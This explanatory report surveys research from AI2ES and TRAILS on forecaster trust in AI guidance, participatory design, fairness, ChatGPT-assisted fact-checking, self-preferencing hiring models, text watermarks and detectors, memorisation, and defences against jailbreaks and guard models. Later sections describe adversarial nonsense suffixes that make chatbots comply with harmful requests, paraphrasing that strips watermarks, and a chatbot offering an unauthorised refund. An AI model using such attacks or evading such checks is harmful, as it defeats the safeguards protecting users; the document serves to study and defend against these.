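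Uncertainty was harder to estimate for thunderstorms over Taiwan. The networks had to predict from satellite images where storms would be an hour later, and storms occupied only 0.75 percent of the pixels. All 125 dropout networks were overconfident, and all 90 that predicted quantiles were underconfident. In a case study, the best network of each kind gave a larger spread for a strong storm area than for a weak, borderline one, the reverse of what a forecaster would want. Dropout did better on a widely used overall score, but the quantile networks did better on the diagnostic plots. Haynes and her colleagues warned that poor uncertainty estimates can easily increase people's trust in a model without making it more trustworthy.

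### Bias without people in the data

Weather data can be biased even though they contain no information about race or sex. In the dewpoint study, one network's lowest predictions were off by about 2°C, probably because very dry air was rare in its training data. In Taiwan, the researchers could train and test only within 100 kilometres of a radar, so the results provide little evidence about storms farther out to sea. Average scores can hide such gaps, and people in poorly observed places may get worse forecasts as a result.

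People add their own bias when they label data. For one AI2ES tool, people sorted storm images into types by hand, although experts often disagree about a storm's type. When the risk communication team showed the tool to forecasters, some trusted it more because people had helped train it, while others saw the hand labels as a source of uncertainty. Forecasters also asked whether the training data covered their own region.

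### What made forecasters trust new guidance

Those comments come from *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews with 16 National Weather Service forecasters between October 2021 and May 2022. Each forecaster saw one of two prototypes. One gave the probability of hail at least an inch across, and the other gave the probability that a storm would be a rotating supercell, part of a line, or disorganized. The developers supplied the technical material but took no part in conducting or analysing the interviews.

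The forecasters first saw a slide of basic information and rated the guidance's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. They then opened six virtual sticky notes with further details, thinking aloud as they read, and sorted each by whether it raised, lowered or didn't affect that trustworthiness. Then they rated the guidance again. Three forecasters refused to give a first rating because they knew too little. The other 13 gave first ratings from 2 to 8, and the final ratings of all 16 ranged from 3.5 to 9.

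| Information on the note | Shown to | Raised | No effect | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How past forecasts compared with events | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| AI technique | 16 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| How developers trained the model | 16 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Who developed it | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm type) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input variables (hail) | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with the official hail outlook (hail) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
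| Results with a second weather model (storm type) | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The forecasters had good reason to value past performance, which is evidence about the model itself. Several had weaker reasons, trusting the guidance more because they knew the developers' institutions or the sources of its data. The developers had trained the network on one weather model's output and then applied it to another's, so the note about the second model described a real risk. It lowered trust for only two of the nine forecasters, and some trusted the guidance more, partly because they already knew the second model.

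Before the interviews, the forecasters had also rated 20 features of guidance as essential, useful or unnecessary. At least half rated each of seven features essential both for training and on duty. These included how well the guidance verifies against observations, when it fails, what goes into it, and whether they could interact with it. Heatmaps and rankings of the most important inputs, which other researchers at the institute had tested, were not among the seven. Forecasters did want to know why a model works or fails, especially when they were learning to use it, so good explanations may still help in training.

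The researchers called the guidance "AI" in some interviews and "new" in others. The label made no meaningful difference to the results they analysed, but with 16 people, only a very large effect would have shown up. The version called "new" also still named the technique, which made two forecasters think of AI.

The main weakness of the design is that every forecaster saw a tool its developers considered promising. Ratings rose as people learned more, but they might also have risen for a bad model with equally polished slides. To find out whether information makes trust more accurate, researchers would have to show some forecasters good guidance and others poor guidance, then compare how much each group trusted it. The ratings also don't measure what forecasters would do during a storm. One forecaster's rating rose from 2 to 8, but that forecaster still wanted personal experience with the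 tool before trusting it further.

The risk communication team extended the interviews. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML*, drew on interviews with 29 forecasters up to July 2023, presumably including the first 16. An American Meteorological Society conference abstract (AMS, 2024) describes similar interviews about guidance for coastal fog, which can disrupt shipping and aviation. The team also asked forecasters what they understand by "explainable" and "interpretable", which developers use freely. In Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability in the Context of AI-Derived Guidance*, a model is explainable if people can understand it with the help of added methods, such as heatmaps, and interpretable if they can understand it without them.

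### Trustworthy to whom?

This research led the team to question whether developers can build trustworthiness into a product. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025), in *(Re) Conceptualizing trustworthy AI*, argue that nobody can completely guarantee trustworthiness or fully build it into a system, and that it depends partly on the users. The interviews support this to a point. A forecaster in Oklahoma may reasonably rely on a hail model trained on Great Plains storms, while a colleague in Oregon should be more careful.

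A workable reading of the 2025 argument is that a model's reliability is a fact, but one that has to be measured for particular users, places and decisions. Trustworthiness can't depend only on what users think, because an overconfident network would then count as trustworthy if enough people trusted it.

Users also need a reason to adopt a tool. Forecasters told Cains and colleagues that they already had more information than they could look at during severe weather. They welcomed the storm-type guidance because it filled a gap, whereas the hail guidance closely resembled an official product. One senior forecaster said the slides were enough to start training staff, but both tools were still prototypes, and the comment showed interest rather than actual use. The institute's best-supported case of practical use remains the sea-turtle forecast, which mainly serves rescuers and shipping. For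 other researchers, Mamalakis and his co-authors published their artificial climate data, and Haynes and her colleagues released four code notebooks.

### Would the findings hold for general-purpose models?

Researchers can still test explanations of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on problems with a known answer. But simple addition is a poor model of language, because a word's contribution isn't always fixed. The effect of "not" in "not dangerous", for example, depends on the next word. The scores are even less likely to carry over to these models, since Input × Gradient scored about 0.8 on one small network and only 0.5 to 0.6 on another built by the same team. It is probably still true of these models that an explanation can sound sensible to an expert without describing what the model did.

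Calibration also applies to chatbots when their answers can be checked. If a chatbot states 80 percent confidence in each of 1,000 factual answers, about 800 should be correct. Business plans and advice to a grieving friend can't be scored this way, because people may never agree on the right answer. Haynes and her colleagues also did not resolve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, which matters more for a model that the public can ask about anything.

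The findings on trust are the hardest to apply outside forecasting. The interviewed forecasters had a median of 16 years in the Weather Service, knew how storms behave and expected every model to fail sometimes. They built trust by watching a tool through many weather events and learning when to adjust for its errors. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash usually has neither the expertise nor the feedback to do this. Even a careful user's experience can go out of date, because the company may replace the chatbot's model with one that makes different mistakes.

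## What did TRAILS find about people, institutions and the governance of AI?

TRAILS studies people such as job applicants, defendants and patients, who usually have no say in which AI systems affect them. Forecasters can compare a tool's predictions with the weather and learn when to ignore it, but these people seldom get the chance to do this. The institute's founders argued that developers should involve them in making the systems.

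### What TRAILS claims for participation

TRAILS divides its research into four areas, described at its launch in UMD Right Now's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023). Katie Shilton, who studies technology ethics at the University of Maryland, led participatory AI, in which affected people help develop and deploy systems. Her colleague Tom Goldstein led machine-learning methods. At George Washington University, the systems engineer David Broniatowski led sense-making, which covers how people interpret AI systems and decide how far to trust them, and Susan Ariel Aaronson led governance. Morgan State University runs community projects on education, and Valerie Reyna of Cornell University contributes research on human judgement. Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist at Maryland, directs the institute.

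According to a project page from the University of Maryland's College of Information, TRAILS applies its work to systems that spread information, such as social media, and to energy-intensive systems, such as autonomous ones. It also planned to have ethnographers, who study people by observing them, examine the institute itself.

Aaronson stated the institute's central claim most strongly in TRAILS's *GW to Co-Lead New $20 million NSF Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2023): "There is no trust without participation and no accountability without participation." Taken literally, the part about trust is false, since most people trust lifts and bank computers they had no part in designing. Daumé was more careful, warning at the launch that people "overtrust" some AI systems and "undertrust" others.

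A testable version of the claim is that if developers give affected people real influence over a system's design, the system will do better on measures of trustworthiness, and people will rely on it more when it is right than when it is wrong.

Suppose a state wants software that flags doubtful claims for unemployment benefit, and 20 teams each build a version. Ten teams, chosen at random, work with claimants with the power to change the design. The other ten spend the same time and money on expert advice. Assessors who don't know which teams worked with claimants then count how many honest people each version flags and measure how long it takes to correct a mistake. Lower error rates in the participatory versions would support the first part of the claim. Testing the second part would require claimants to use both good and bad versions. Participation would have merely reassured them if it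 raised their trust in the bad versions as much as in the good ones.

### Twenty-five seed grants

TRAILS spends part of its award on seed grants, which start new projects and help teams compete for outside money. It made eight grants totaling just over $1.5 million in January 2024 (GW Today, *TRAILS AI Institute Announces First Round of Seed Funding*, 2024). Five more followed that September, totaling $685,000 (UMIACS, Maryland's institute for advanced computer studies, *TRAILS AI Institute Announces Second Round of Seed Funding*, 2024). TRAILS (2025) announced seven totaling just over $750,000 in July 2025, and Ventsias (2026) reported another five totaling just over $515,000 in August 2026.

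The four rounds of grants total about $3.45 million, or roughly 17 percent of the planned $20 million. The average grant fell from about $190,000 in the first round to about $103,000 in the fourth. Broniatowski, the institute's deputy director, is on five of the 25 teams.

The table puts each project under the subject that seems most central to it, though some fit more than one. The study of false health information, for example, is about both health and trust.

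| Subject | January 2024 | September 2024 | July 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people understand and trust AI (5) | Warnings about biased output; spotting wrong translations | False health information from AI | – | Trust after AI failures; how people express trust in words |
| Education and AI literacy (4) | – | Tools for teaching music, art and physical education; guide for university teams that build with language models | AI education for young people and families | Certificate in AI for public health |
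| Health, care and disability (3) | Robots for families of autistic children; chatbot for smokers who want to quit; robots that convey nonverbal cues between blind and sighted people | – | – | – |
| Law and fairness (3) | Copyright and artists' styles; effort-aware fairness | – | How jurors judge copying by AI | – |
| Governance (3) | Research database for policymakers | – | Lessons from more mature industries | AI in local government |
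| Testing AI models (3) | – | – | Auditing tools; hard questions about images; public red teaming | – |
| Disasters and other crises (2) | – | Social media in a crisis | Evacuation decisions in wildfires | – |
| Autonomous vehicles (2) | – | Safer self-driving cars | – | Safer drones |

In most of these projects, researchers study the people and institutions that use AI, but few of the project descriptions give affected people a role in design. Young people, parents and teachers were to join a design study of AI education. Students were to help design the public-health certificate, though it is a set of courses, not an AI system.

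The public red-teaming project comes closest to testing the participation claim. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The team planned competitions in which people would look for flaws in systems like ChatGPT, and planned to study how taking part affects their trust. To learn whether participation also makes the systems more trustworthy, the researchers would have to check whether developers fixed the flaws.

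In its second funding round, TRAILS gave a seed grant to researchers at Morgan State and Maryland to adapt AI tools for mathematics teaching to music, visual arts and physical education. Broniatowski later said that a series of further grants followed, the last being $4.5 million from the Gates Foundation and the Walton Family Foundation. He placed the project in the first round, but his description matches only this one. The $4.5 million was for mathematics teaching, which the tools already supported before TRAILS was involved, so it is hard to say how much the seed grant contributed.

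### Fairness that counts effort

A first-round project by Daumé, Furong Huang, Zubin Jelveh and Donald Braman set out to measure fairness in terms of effort. *Effort-aware Fairness* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea. All four grant holders are among the paper's nine authors, which links it to the seed grant, though less firmly than a funding note would.

The usual fairness measures compare people as they are now. Suppose two loan applicants have the same income, but one grew up in poverty and had to work much harder to reach it. A lender's model that treats them alike would pass. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to take the past into account, and they followed philosophers who define effort as a force against resistance. Newton's second law, in which force equals mass times acceleration, gave them a formula:

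effort = inertia × acceleration

Inertia stands for disadvantages beyond a person's control, such as childhood poverty. Acceleration describes how a relevant feature, such as income or the number of arrests, has been changing. The researchers calculate it from running totals. If someone earns $60,000, $90,000 and $100,000 in three successive years, the running totals are $60,000, $150,000 and $250,000. The total grows by $90,000 in the second year and $100,000 in the third, so the acceleration is $10,000, which is the latest annual raise. The same calculation on the annual incomes would give minus $20,000, because the second raise was smaller than the first. A person whose income kept rising would then look as if they had stopped trying.

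Effort then helps to determine how different two people are:

distance = √[α × (difference in effort)² + (1 − α) × (difference in totals)²]

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much effort counts. A model is fair to individuals if its scores for any two people differ by less than the distance between them. Take two defendants with six arrests each. One had three arrests in the first year, two in the second and one in the third, and the other had one, two and three. Judged by their totals alone, they should get the same risk score. But in the last year the first defendant's arrests fell by one and the other's rose by one. If both have an inertia of 1, their efforts are 1 and −1. With α at 0.5, the distance between them is √(0.5 × 2²), or about 1.4, so the model may score them differently.

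The rule only limits how far apart the scores may be, so a model that rated the improving defendant the more dangerous of the two could also pass. A separate test for groups requires that people who made similar efforts have the same chance of a given prediction, whatever their race, sex or age.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment to test whether ordinary people think this way. Participants gave more weight to how a feature had changed over time than to its total. The researchers then showed how to calculate the measures on two real datasets. The first contains Maryland court records from 2012 to 2020, with more than 4.4 million District Court and 700,000 Circuit Court cases. The second is from a Federal Reserve survey that followed 704 households from 2019 to 2022.

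The experiment supports the formula as a description of what people consider fair, but doesn't show that it measures effort. Arrests can fall because the police patrol a neighbourhood less, and incomes can rise because an employer is doing well. An auditor who used the formula would credit both changes to the individual.

### Checking facts with a chatbot

The best-documented TRAILS experiment on trust concerns people who use a chatbot to check facts. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, recruited 80 people online and asked each to judge whether 20 claims were true. Half of the claims were true, and all came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool others.

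The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on the same paragraphs. The fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false. The fifth saw the paragraphs and the same single explanation as the third group. The model was GPT-3.5, and its verdicts were right 78 percent of the time.

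Across all claims, people were right 59 percent of the time without help, 73 percent with the paragraphs and 74 percent with the explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. The researchers then separated the claims that ChatGPT had labeled correctly from those it had got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
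|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than chance. Many said that the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject. The participants scored 74 percent on average, slightly less than the roughly 78 percent they would have scored by always copying ChatGPT's verdict.

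Both remedies had drawbacks. Showing people arguments for both sides stopped them from accepting ChatGPT's mistakes, but it also removed much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right. People who saw both the paragraphs and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and did not do significantly better than people who saw only the paragraphs.

This design has an advantage over the AI2ES interviews with forecasters because participants saw both good and bad advice, so the researchers could measure whether they relied on the right advice. The study also provides evidence against Aaronson's slogan, since participants trusted ChatGPT, often too much, without having any part in its design.

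The groups were small, though, and each person who read explanations saw only four or five wrong ones, so the 35 percent figure is imprecise. The model is also several generations old. Compared with the paragraphs, the explanations raised people's scores by 8 points when they were right and lowered them by 19 when they were wrong. If people kept reacting this way, explanations from any model with more than about 70 percent accuracy would lead to higher average scores than the paragraphs. With a model that is right 95 percent of the time, people would score about 84 percent with explanations and 78 percent with paragraphs.

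But people might not keep reacting this way. They overruled wrong explanations most often because the explanations contradicted themselves. Newer models probably contradict themselves less, so people may find their remaining mistakes harder to catch. The average also matters less in a hospital or a court, where a single mistake can do serious harm.

The funding note names TRAILS and its award number, so the study counts as institute work. It also lists support for individual authors from a US Army grant and a Shanghai research centre. The researchers generated ChatGPT's answers in July and August 2023, just after the TRAILS award began, and had probably planned much of the study earlier.

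### Hiring models that favour their own writing

Job applicants increasingly use language models to write their résumés, and employers use them to choose among applicants. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether this gives an advantage to applicants who happen to use the employer's model. The study used 2,245 résumés written by people before such models were in wide use. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one for the same candidate, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

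The measure of bias is a difference between two rates:

self-preference = rate of choosing its own summary − rate of choosing the human summary

A model that picks its own summary 90 times out of 100 has a self-preference of 80 percentage points. GPT-4o scored almost 98 points. Part of this preference could be due to better writing, so the researchers adjusted for features such as length, vocabulary, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé. Six of the models then scored between 67 and 82 points. The three smallest models scored 28, 12 and −1.

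In a UMD study of AI hiring tools, models chose their own résumé summaries about 83 to 91 percent of the time. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds* gives the rate as "roughly 67% to 82% of the time", but those figures are the gap, in percentage points, between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the other one.

The researchers also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each run, a model picked four finalists from ten résumés, two for each of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and one with the model's own. An unbiased model would have picked two résumés with human summaries on average. The models favoured their own versions in every occupation, by 23 to 60 points, with the largest gaps in sales and accounting. If these points compare shares of the shortlist, a gap of 60 means the model's own versions took about 3.2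 of the four places. Real applicants differ in qualifications as well as prose, so the effect on actual hiring could be much smaller.

The size of the effect may also partly reflect how many facts the models included, since they wrote their summaries after reading the rest of the résumé. In one example from the appendix, the applicant mostly described a friendly and outgoing attitude, while GPT-4o listed a degree, two languages and several past jobs. A screener choosing the stronger candidate by skills and experience would have good reason to prefer GPT-4o's summary. When the models only polished the human summaries, the adjusted gap for the same six fell to between 47 and 69 points, which is still large.

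The term "self-preference" may also be too narrow. GPT-4o preferred summaries by another model, DeepSeek-V3, to its own. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two other models, but only by 12 and 16 points after adjustment. Much of the bias against human writing could therefore be a general preference for machine-written prose. Applicants who wrote their own summaries would be at a disadvantage either way, but those who used a different model from the employer's might not lose much.

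Xu and colleagues tried two remedies for self-preference. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the score from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for Meta's Llama 3.3. Letting two very small models vote alongside the main one lowered the scores to between 23 and 30. An employer should check that such a panel still picks good candidates, since a model that chose at random would also show no self-preference.

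TRAILS promotes this study because Xu is a doctoral student affiliated with the institute. The two-page version that Xu and colleagues published at a 2025 conference has no funding note, so under the funding-note rule it does not count as evidence of what the award paid for.

### Governance and the work with NIST

The self-preference bias found in the hiring study depends on which software an applicant used, so an audit that compares outcomes by race or sex could miss it. Xu and colleagues suggest that employers disclose their use of AI in screening and that outside auditors test for this bias.

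TRAILS also awarded seed grants for research on governance and law. Shilton and two colleagues planned case studies of local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C., to learn how officials define trustworthy AI and whether they involve the public in decisions about it. Zoe Szajnfarber, a systems engineer at George Washington University, observed that AI rules often focus on the model or its data, while more mature fields assign different risks to different levels and actors. In aviation, for instance, separate rules cover aircraft, pilots and air traffic control. She wants to adapt that approach to AI.

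A project on copyright concerns how jurors judge whether one work is substantially similar to another, a question courts often have to decide. Reyna and her colleagues planned experiments in which potential jurors read about works that share either an overall impression or particular surface details. The researchers would also vary how they explain what the AI did to the original. If the explanation alone changed people's verdicts, lawyers and judges would need to take care over how they describe the technology. These are plans, so they are evidence of TRAILS's agenda more than of its findings.

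Several seed projects aim to produce the kinds of measures and benchmarks that NSF wanted TRAILS to develop with NIST. One team is building open-source software that lets people test a language model for the properties that matter in their setting. Another is collecting hard questions about images so it can compare models with skilled people. A third wants to measure trust from the words people use in surveys.

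TRAILS doesn't describe a role for NIST in any of these three projects or name outside users of the results. The only seed project that TRAILS links to NIST's technical work is the guide for university teams that build with language models. The guide was planned around protocols that NIST had already published, so TRAILS was using NIST's guidance here, not contributing to it. None of the four seed announcements mentions a benchmark, testbed or certification method from the partnership. But the seed grants account for only about a sixth of the award, and TRAILS and NIST may have developed some together through other work.

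### Participation, trust and trustworthiness

Participation can be a token gesture. A city might buy a system to set priorities for housing repairs, hold two workshops with tenants and then change only the wording on its website. Tenants who felt that officials had listened might trust the system more, even though it would make the same mistakes. The workshops would be worse than no participation if they made tenants less likely to challenge a wrong decision. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two conferences on AI and society, makes the general point that people can form realistic expectations of a system only if they judge its trustworthiness accurately.

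Broniatowski, one of the institute's leaders, argued at the launch that many of AI's harms fall on underrepresented people "because their concerns are not reflected in the design process". He added that users may think a system's output is objective when it carries the biases of its designers or of the people who labelled its data. On this view, participants bring knowledge that designers lack. For example, a tenant may know that many of her neighbours report repairs by telephone and so never appear in the data. If the developers act on what she tells them, the system improves.

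That answer depends on developers making changes, and TRAILS's leaders don't always separate better systems from more willing users. Daumé said in 2025 that if people don't see what they care about reflected in AI, "they're not going to trust it", and then they won't want to use it. But a token process could make people as willing to use AI as a real one. To tell the two apart, researchers could record what participants asked for, which requests the developers accepted and whether those changes reduced errors. The studies of fact-checking, hiring and fairness did not compare systems built with participation to systems built without it, so they did not test the institute's main claim.

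The same problem arises in a project that TRAILS funded in August 2026. Broniatowski and Reyna plan to use reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, to study why people react differently to the same failure. They will test whether explanations that fit a person's values rebuild trust better than detailed technical information. Rebuilding trust is a good result only if the developer has fixed the fault, because otherwise a persuasive explanation would lead people back to a system that may fail them again. The researchers would learn more if they included unrepaired failures and checked whether people's trust stayed low.

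## What did TRAILS-supported researchers produce on the robustness of AI models?

Tom Goldstein led the machine-learning branch of TRAILS at its launch. His research group at the University of Maryland studies how language models fail and how people misuse them. At least four of the group's papers from 2023 to 2025 list the TRAILS award in their funding notes. They cover watermarks in machine-written text, ways to detect such text without a watermark, models that reproduce their training data, and guard models that check a chatbot's replies. TRAILS has also funded robustness research on physical machines, including through the seed grant for safer drones.

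Three of the four papers list TRAILS last among many funders, including Capital One, Amazon, the foundation Open Philanthropy, research programs of the US Navy and Air Force, and another NSF grant. The guard-model paper lists only TRAILS, Capital One and a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. All four count as institute work under the funding-note rule, but the TRAILS award probably made the most difference to the guard-model paper.

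### Hiding a signal in machine-written text

The owner of a language model can build a hidden statistical signal, or watermark, into everything the model writes, to help websites recognise and remove machine-written fake reviews. Goldstein's group published its watermarking method in January 2023, before the TRAILS award began. A follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), names the award and tests whether the watermark survives editing.

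A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. To add the watermark, the software uses a secret rule and the previous token to mark a fixed share of the vocabulary, g, as "green", then adds a bonus to the green tokens' scores before the model picks. The bonus used in most of the experiments raises the odds of picking a green token over a non-green one about sevenfold. If only one word makes sense, the model still writes it, whether or not it is green, but where "big", "large" and "huge" would all fit, it usually writes a green one.

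Anyone who has the secret rule can work out which tokens were green at each point, without access to the model. In a human text of T tokens, about gT will be green by chance. The detector counts the actual number, G, and computes:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

If a text has 200 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, chance would give about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A text with 90 green tokens has 40 more than expected, so z is 40 divided by 6.1, or about 6.5. Fewer than one human text in a billion would have that many.

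Rewriting lowers the share of green tokens, but seldom all the way to chance, because people keep names and phrases from the original. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give a formula for how much text the detector then needs:

T = z² (1 − g) / (g ε²)

Here ε is how far the green share exceeds g, as a fraction of g. To wrongly flag only one human text in 100,000, the detector must require a z of about 4.3. When 45 percent of tokens are green, as in the example, ε is 0.8 and 85 tokens are enough to reach that threshold. If rewriting cuts the green share to 32 percent, ε falls to 0.28 and the detector needs about 700 tokens.

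The experiments followed this pattern. The researchers measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random watermarked text higher than a random human-written one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For unedited watermarked text, the AUC was above 0.999. When GPT-3.5 or a specialised paraphrasing model rewrote the text, the AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.15 for texts of about 200 tokens, and by less than 0.1 for texts that were 600 tokens long before rewriting.

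Human rewriting weakened the watermark more. Fourteen graduate students tried to remove it while keeping the text's meaning and length, with gift certificates for the three best. The detector still detected the watermark after an average of 800 tokens, or about 600 words, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Most product reviews and social media posts are far shorter than that, and AI-generated ones are among the abuses the researchers hoped to reduce.

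The results are less clear for watermarked passages pasted into human writing. For a 600-token document that is one-quarter watermarked, the paper reports an AUC above 0.95 in its introduction but below 0.85 in its results. The two figures may come from different detectors, since the researchers also built one that looks for the most suspicious stretch of a document. This detector beat the other methods when only a tenth of the text was watermarked. A system that stores everything the model has written and searches for matches did as well or better against paraphrasing.

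The students knew that the text had a watermark but didn't know the secret rule, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently motivated attacker can break the watermark. A watermark also depends on the model's owner to add it, and someone who runs an open model can leave it out. TRAILS probably contributed little to this study, which first appeared in June 2023, the month the award began, although the researchers later revised it. The tests covered paraphrasing models available in 2023, and newer ones may keep the meaning while reusing less of the wording.

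### Recognising text without a watermark

Without a watermark, a detector has to rely on how predictable a text is. Language models tend to write text that other language models can predict well, while people choose less expected words. But this test can fail when the detector doesn't have the prompt. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer will be hard to predict without the prompt, and a simple detector will attribute it to a person.

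Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, got around this by using two closely related models:

Binoculars score = surprise at the text ÷ surprise at the other model's predictions

The top line measures how unexpected the actual words are to one model, and the bottom line measures how unexpected that model would find the other model's predictions for the same text. An odd subject raises both, so its effect largely cancels out. Human writing scores about 1 on average, and machine writing scores lower. A GPT-4 passage about a capybara scored 0.73, well below the cut-off of 0.901.

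The method detected over 90 percent of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays without being trained on ChatGPT's output, at a cut-off strict enough to flag only one human text in 10,000. Telling a model to write like a pirate lowered the detection rate by only 1 percent. The method was much weaker on Urdu and Bulgarian, where it often misclassified machine text as human. It also classified three of eleven famous texts, including the US Constitution, as machine-written because language models have largely memorised them.

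False accusations are the most serious problem for detectors. In an earlier study, commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48 to 76 percent of English essays by non-native speakers. Binoculars classified 99.67 percent of learners' essays correctly. Its error rate of one in 300 is still about 30 times the headline rate, perhaps because the researchers used a different cut-off. A university that checked 30,000 honest essays would accuse about 100 students at that rate, compared with 3 at the headline rate.

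Hans and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to evade the detector. They also describe a debate over whether detection can work at all. Two other Maryland groups had contributed to that debate in early 2023, before the TRAILS award. Soheil Feizi's group was among those who stressed the limits of detection, since a model that wrote exactly as people do would be undetectable by definition. Furong Huang's group replied that any model that writes less like people than that is detectable in principle, given enough samples. Both can be right, but as models improve, detectors would need longer texts, and many texts people want to check are short.

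### Models that recite their training data

A language model can also memorise passages from its training data and reproduce them word for word, which may infringe copyright or reveal personal details. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, proposed a small change to training to prevent this.

In ordinary training, the model predicts each token of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the correct token more likely next time. Goldfish training skips this adjustment for some tokens, typically one in four. The model still reads the skipped tokens but never learns to produce them at that point in the passage. When it later tries to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the original. The 13 tokens before each token determine whether it is skipped, so the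 same tokens are skipped in every copy of the passage on the web. If they were chosen at random, the model would eventually learn them from other copies.

The researchers illustrate the effect with a calculation. If a model has memorised a passage well enough to get each token right with probability 0.999, it will recite 256 tokens perfectly 77 percent of the time. If it has to guess every third token, and guesses right 95 percent of the time, the figure drops to about 1 percent. But for a string of 16 tokens, the figure drops only from 98 to 75 percent. The method may therefore do little for a phone number or a password, even though protecting privacy is one of its purposes.

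The most extreme experiment trained a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 100 Wikipedia articles, 100 times each. The model could reproduce 84 of the articles exactly after ordinary training and none after goldfish training. In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times, into a training set of 20 billion tokens for a smaller model. The goldfish versions reproduced these passages about as poorly as a model that had never been trained on them, and did about as well as ordinary models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Goldfish training takes longer, because the model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion.

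Goldfish training is much less effective at hiding whether a document was in the training data. In the researchers' stronger test, an outsider could identify well over 60 percent of the training documents with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. An attacker who searched through many possible continuations also recovered more text, except when the gaps were most frequent. Hans and colleagues say the method has no guarantees, and they leave open how well it works on much larger models, which memorise more.

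### Defences against hostile prompts

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) is the group's most direct work on hostile inputs. It appeared three months after the award began, but it can't be credited to TRAILS because it has no funding note. It is still useful for judging what the credited papers leave out.

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Earlier in 2023, other researchers had shown that a computer search could find strings of apparent nonsense that made many chatbots comply when added to such a request. Jain and his colleagues tested simple defences against these strings on small open models. In one defence, ChatGPT reworded each request before it reached the model. The table shows how often the models complied.

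| Model | Attack, no defence | Attack, request reworded | Harmful request, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Rewording prompts removed almost all of the attack's effect, but made answers to ordinary requests about 10 to 15 percent worse. It did not help Alpaca, which rarely refused anything even without an attack. A filter that blocked unusually unpredictable text stopped virtually every attack, but a stricter version also blocked about one in ten ordinary requests. Training a model on human-written hostile prompts barely helped, and the attack still succeeded at least 95 percent of the time.

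The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the defences. When the search also had to produce natural-looking text, more attacks got past the filter, but fewer made the model comply. Attackers could beat the rewording defence more easily if they had full access to the model that did the rewording. The scoring was crude, since any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a successful attack, even if the reply was useless. Jain and colleagues warned that the defences looked strong partly because the search methods of 2023 were slow and weak, and that this could change quickly.

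### Guard models with rules that users can change

Many companies run a second model, called a guard, to check a chatbot's replies. Most guards learn a fixed list of harms such as violence and hate speech, so they miss problems specific to one business. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a refund that its chatbot wrongly offered. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained guards that take a company's own rules as input and check conversations against them.

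The team wrote about 500 rules by hand, such as "Do not give discounts", and had language models expand them to 5,000. It used these to build 40,000 policies of one or more rules, along with invented conversations that followed or broke them. GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time, because models judge single rules more reliably than long lists. People who checked 743 of the harder examples agreed with 92.6 percent of the labels. The test set, DynaBench, has 543 carefully written examples and shares no rules with the training data.

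The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a guard catches most violations and raises few false alarms.

| Guard | Custom rules (DynaBench) | Average of six safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 73.1 | 81.1 |
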